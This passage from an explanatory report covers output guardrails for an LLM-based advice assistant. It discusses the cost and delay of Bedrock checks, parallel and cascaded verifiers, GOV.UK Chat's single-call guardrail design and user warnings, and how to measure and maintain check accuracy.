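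Bedrock can also become expensive when it checks an answer in small pieces. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters, so the charity's 2,000-character answer would need 40 checks. Amazon charges for each type of safeguard in units of 1,000 characters, and a 600-character piece counts as a full unit, according to AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*. Three safeguards would therefore use 120 units on that answer at the default interval and six at an interval of 1,000 characters.

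The same guide describes a team of 15 programmers whose coding assistants began to stall. Each 5,000-character function triggered 100 checks, so 15 functions triggered 1,500 checks, and the service rejected some requests. AWS recommends checking code when it is finished or about to enter a file, instead of checking every fragment.

### Shorter verdicts, parallel checks and cascades

A verifier can save time by giving its verdict before its explanation. In *Protect* (2025), the wrapper gets a label for a text in a median of 65 milliseconds and can act on it while the model writes its reasons for the log. In *RealGuard* (2026), models that gave only a verdict took 29 to 68 milliseconds, and generating a written audit took another 218 to 245. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) limits the verdict to a single token. Its median time was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and nine in ten calls finished within about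 60, excluding the network and the rest of the application. However, a model that gives its verdict immediately can't reason first, which may matter when checking a complicated deadline.

When checks run in parallel, the user waits only as long as the slowest one takes. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* suggests this for applications where delay matters. Suppose text matching takes 10 milliseconds, a bias classifier takes 100, an evidence check takes 76 (as fast as HaluGate) and a prompted verifier takes 1,500. Running them in parallel would cut the wait from 1,686 milliseconds to 1,500, which the tenant would barely notice. With four prompted verifiers, the wait would fall from six seconds to one and a half. Parallel checks don't reduce the bill, and they are more likely to exceed a provider's limit on simultaneous requests.

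A cascade reduces the bill by sending only some answers to the expensive verifier. A cheap check first scores every answer for risk. The wrapper delivers answers with a clearly low risk, acts on those with a clearly high risk and sends the rest to a large model. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) applies this idea to medical assistants, with a first check that must run within milliseconds on the application's own server. It cites FrugalGPT, a 2023 system that tries progressively stronger models, as an earlier cascade. The paper notes that a miss can harm a patient while a false alarm interrupts a clinician's work, so the first check should clear an answer only when the risk is very low.

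If the charity's cheap check adds 7% to the bill and sends 15% of answers to the reasoning verifier, the total added cost is 7% + 0.15 × 173%, or about 33%. If the cheap check wrongly passes 30 of the 300 faulty answers and the verifier catches 85% of the other 270, the two together catch about 230. Sending every answer straight to the verifier would catch 255, but would add 173% to the bill, more than five times as much.

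A cascade depends on how well the cheap check identifies doubtful answers, and in Do Rosario and Atef's test the check did no better than random selection. The charity should compare its own check with random selection before it pays for a cascade. It should also measure the slowest response times as well as the average, because tenants whose answers go to the large model wait the full 21 seconds.

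### GOV.UK Chat's single checking call

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from British government guidance, much as the charity's assistant does from its own. Before a public pilot, testers who tried to provoke bad answers found problems that the team didn't think it could fix by improving the prompt. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024), a decision record dated 9 July 2024, compares three designs for an output check:

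| Design | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Transparent, and each rule can have its own model | Higher cost, more delay, rate limits |
| One call for all the rules | Cheaper and faster | Less transparent, and a complex prompt may fail |
| A model trained on example answers | Accurate and tailored | Needs many examples, retraining and extra running costs |

The team chose one call to GPT-4o after each answer. In its tests, a single call was accurate and used fewer tokens and less time than several calls. At the charity's token counts, four separate calls at the generator's price would add 292% to the bill, while one call with 900 extra tokens of rules would add 91%.

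The pilot's deadline also influenced the decision. The team dropped the trained model after preliminary work with GPT-3.5, which, according to the record, left no evidence for comparing it with the chosen design. The record also contains no error rates. The team saw false alarms as the main risk to users and accepted missed faults because the pilot was closed, so it gave misses little weight in the threshold rule. Misses matter more when a service opens to the public, so the same threshold may no longer be right.

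A single call can still identify which rule failed. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes a version in which the model returns either a pass or a list of numbers, such as "3, 4", and the code converts the numbers to the names of the broken rules. Developers can then rerun the prompt and ask for the model's reasoning. Under the 2024 decision, users got one general message. The rules cover faults such as personal information, advice on illegal acts and political rhetoric, and checking for these would not catch a wrong deadline.

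GOV.UK Chat relies partly on its users to catch factual mistakes. Early warnings on the start page didn't work well enough, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Some people believed answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and others were confident they would spot any error. The team replaced the warnings with a series of timed messages that explained hallucination and asked users to choose "I understand" or "tell me more". Each answer also had links under the heading "check this answer". With these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate.

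In a comment on that post, Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council objected that most of the effort seemed to go into explaining why the product wasn't good enough. The objection has some merit, because a warning leaves the checking to the user, who knows least about the subject. The links are more useful because they take the user to the passage that answers the question.

The models have changed since then. *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record published by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) in October 2025, lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the only language model. The same model therefore routes questions, writes answers and checks them. This matters less for checking tone or personal information than it would for checking facts, because problems with tone or personal information are visible in the text.

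The team also changed how its software calls Claude, partly to save money on repeated instructions. Prompt caching lets a provider store the processed form of a prompt's fixed opening and reuse it. The Government Digital Service's *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) explains that the earlier interface could reliably cache only the whole system prompt. That prompt included the retrieved passages, so the cache helped only if the next question retrieved the same passages in the same order. The new interface can cache the fixed part alone.

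GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), which credits both the team's work and better models. Many of the answers that still failed covered only part of the question. The chatbot now asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and it answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

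The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) describes a question-answering service that launched in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, after a quiet release in which more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. The service releases each answer only after it passes its checks. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster ones. Streaming also tested well, but the team hasn't switched it on because some of the safety checks would need a redesign.

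### Keeping the checks accurate

An owner can test a new check on real traffic before it affects anyone. Databricks, a data and AI platform, has a "Log" mode that records a check's results without blocking or changing the answers. Bedrock's detect mode has a similar purpose, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025). A few weeks of logs would show the charity how many answers the check would have stopped, and advisers could read a sample of those answers to see how many were sound.

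After launch, the log should record each flagged draft with the rule that flagged it, its score, the model and prompt versions, and an adviser's verdict. By reviewing 100 flagged drafts, the charity could estimate its check's precision as 38%, give or take about 10 percentage points. Reading them is also the quickest way to find a badly worded rule, such as one that blocks every letter containing an address. The log will contain tenants' messages, so the charity has to limit who can read them and how long they are kept. GOV.UK Chat keeps questions and answers for 12 months.

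Missed faults are harder to count. Only 60 of the 9,372 answers that pass the check are faulty, so an adviser who read 500 of them at random would find about three. The charity needs a labelled test set with a much higher proportion of faulty answers than its real traffic, including some that staff have planted. With 200 faulty answers, a measured catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the charity could detect a fall to 70% but not to 77%.

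GOV.UK Chat's developers combine all these methods. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes automated tests on labelled data, manual reviews of conversations, and live monitoring that flags possible problems for people to examine. The developers avoid fixes aimed at a single question because the service covers hundreds of thousands of pages, and a fix for one topic may not work for others.

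Changing the prompt or a threshold is as good a reason to rerun the test set as changing the model, and advisers should add each new fault they find to the set. The labels also need updating when the facts change. If the deadline for the dispute service changes from three months to two, every answer that says "three months" becomes faulty, and a check that correctly blocks those answers will appear to have got worse until somebody relabels them.
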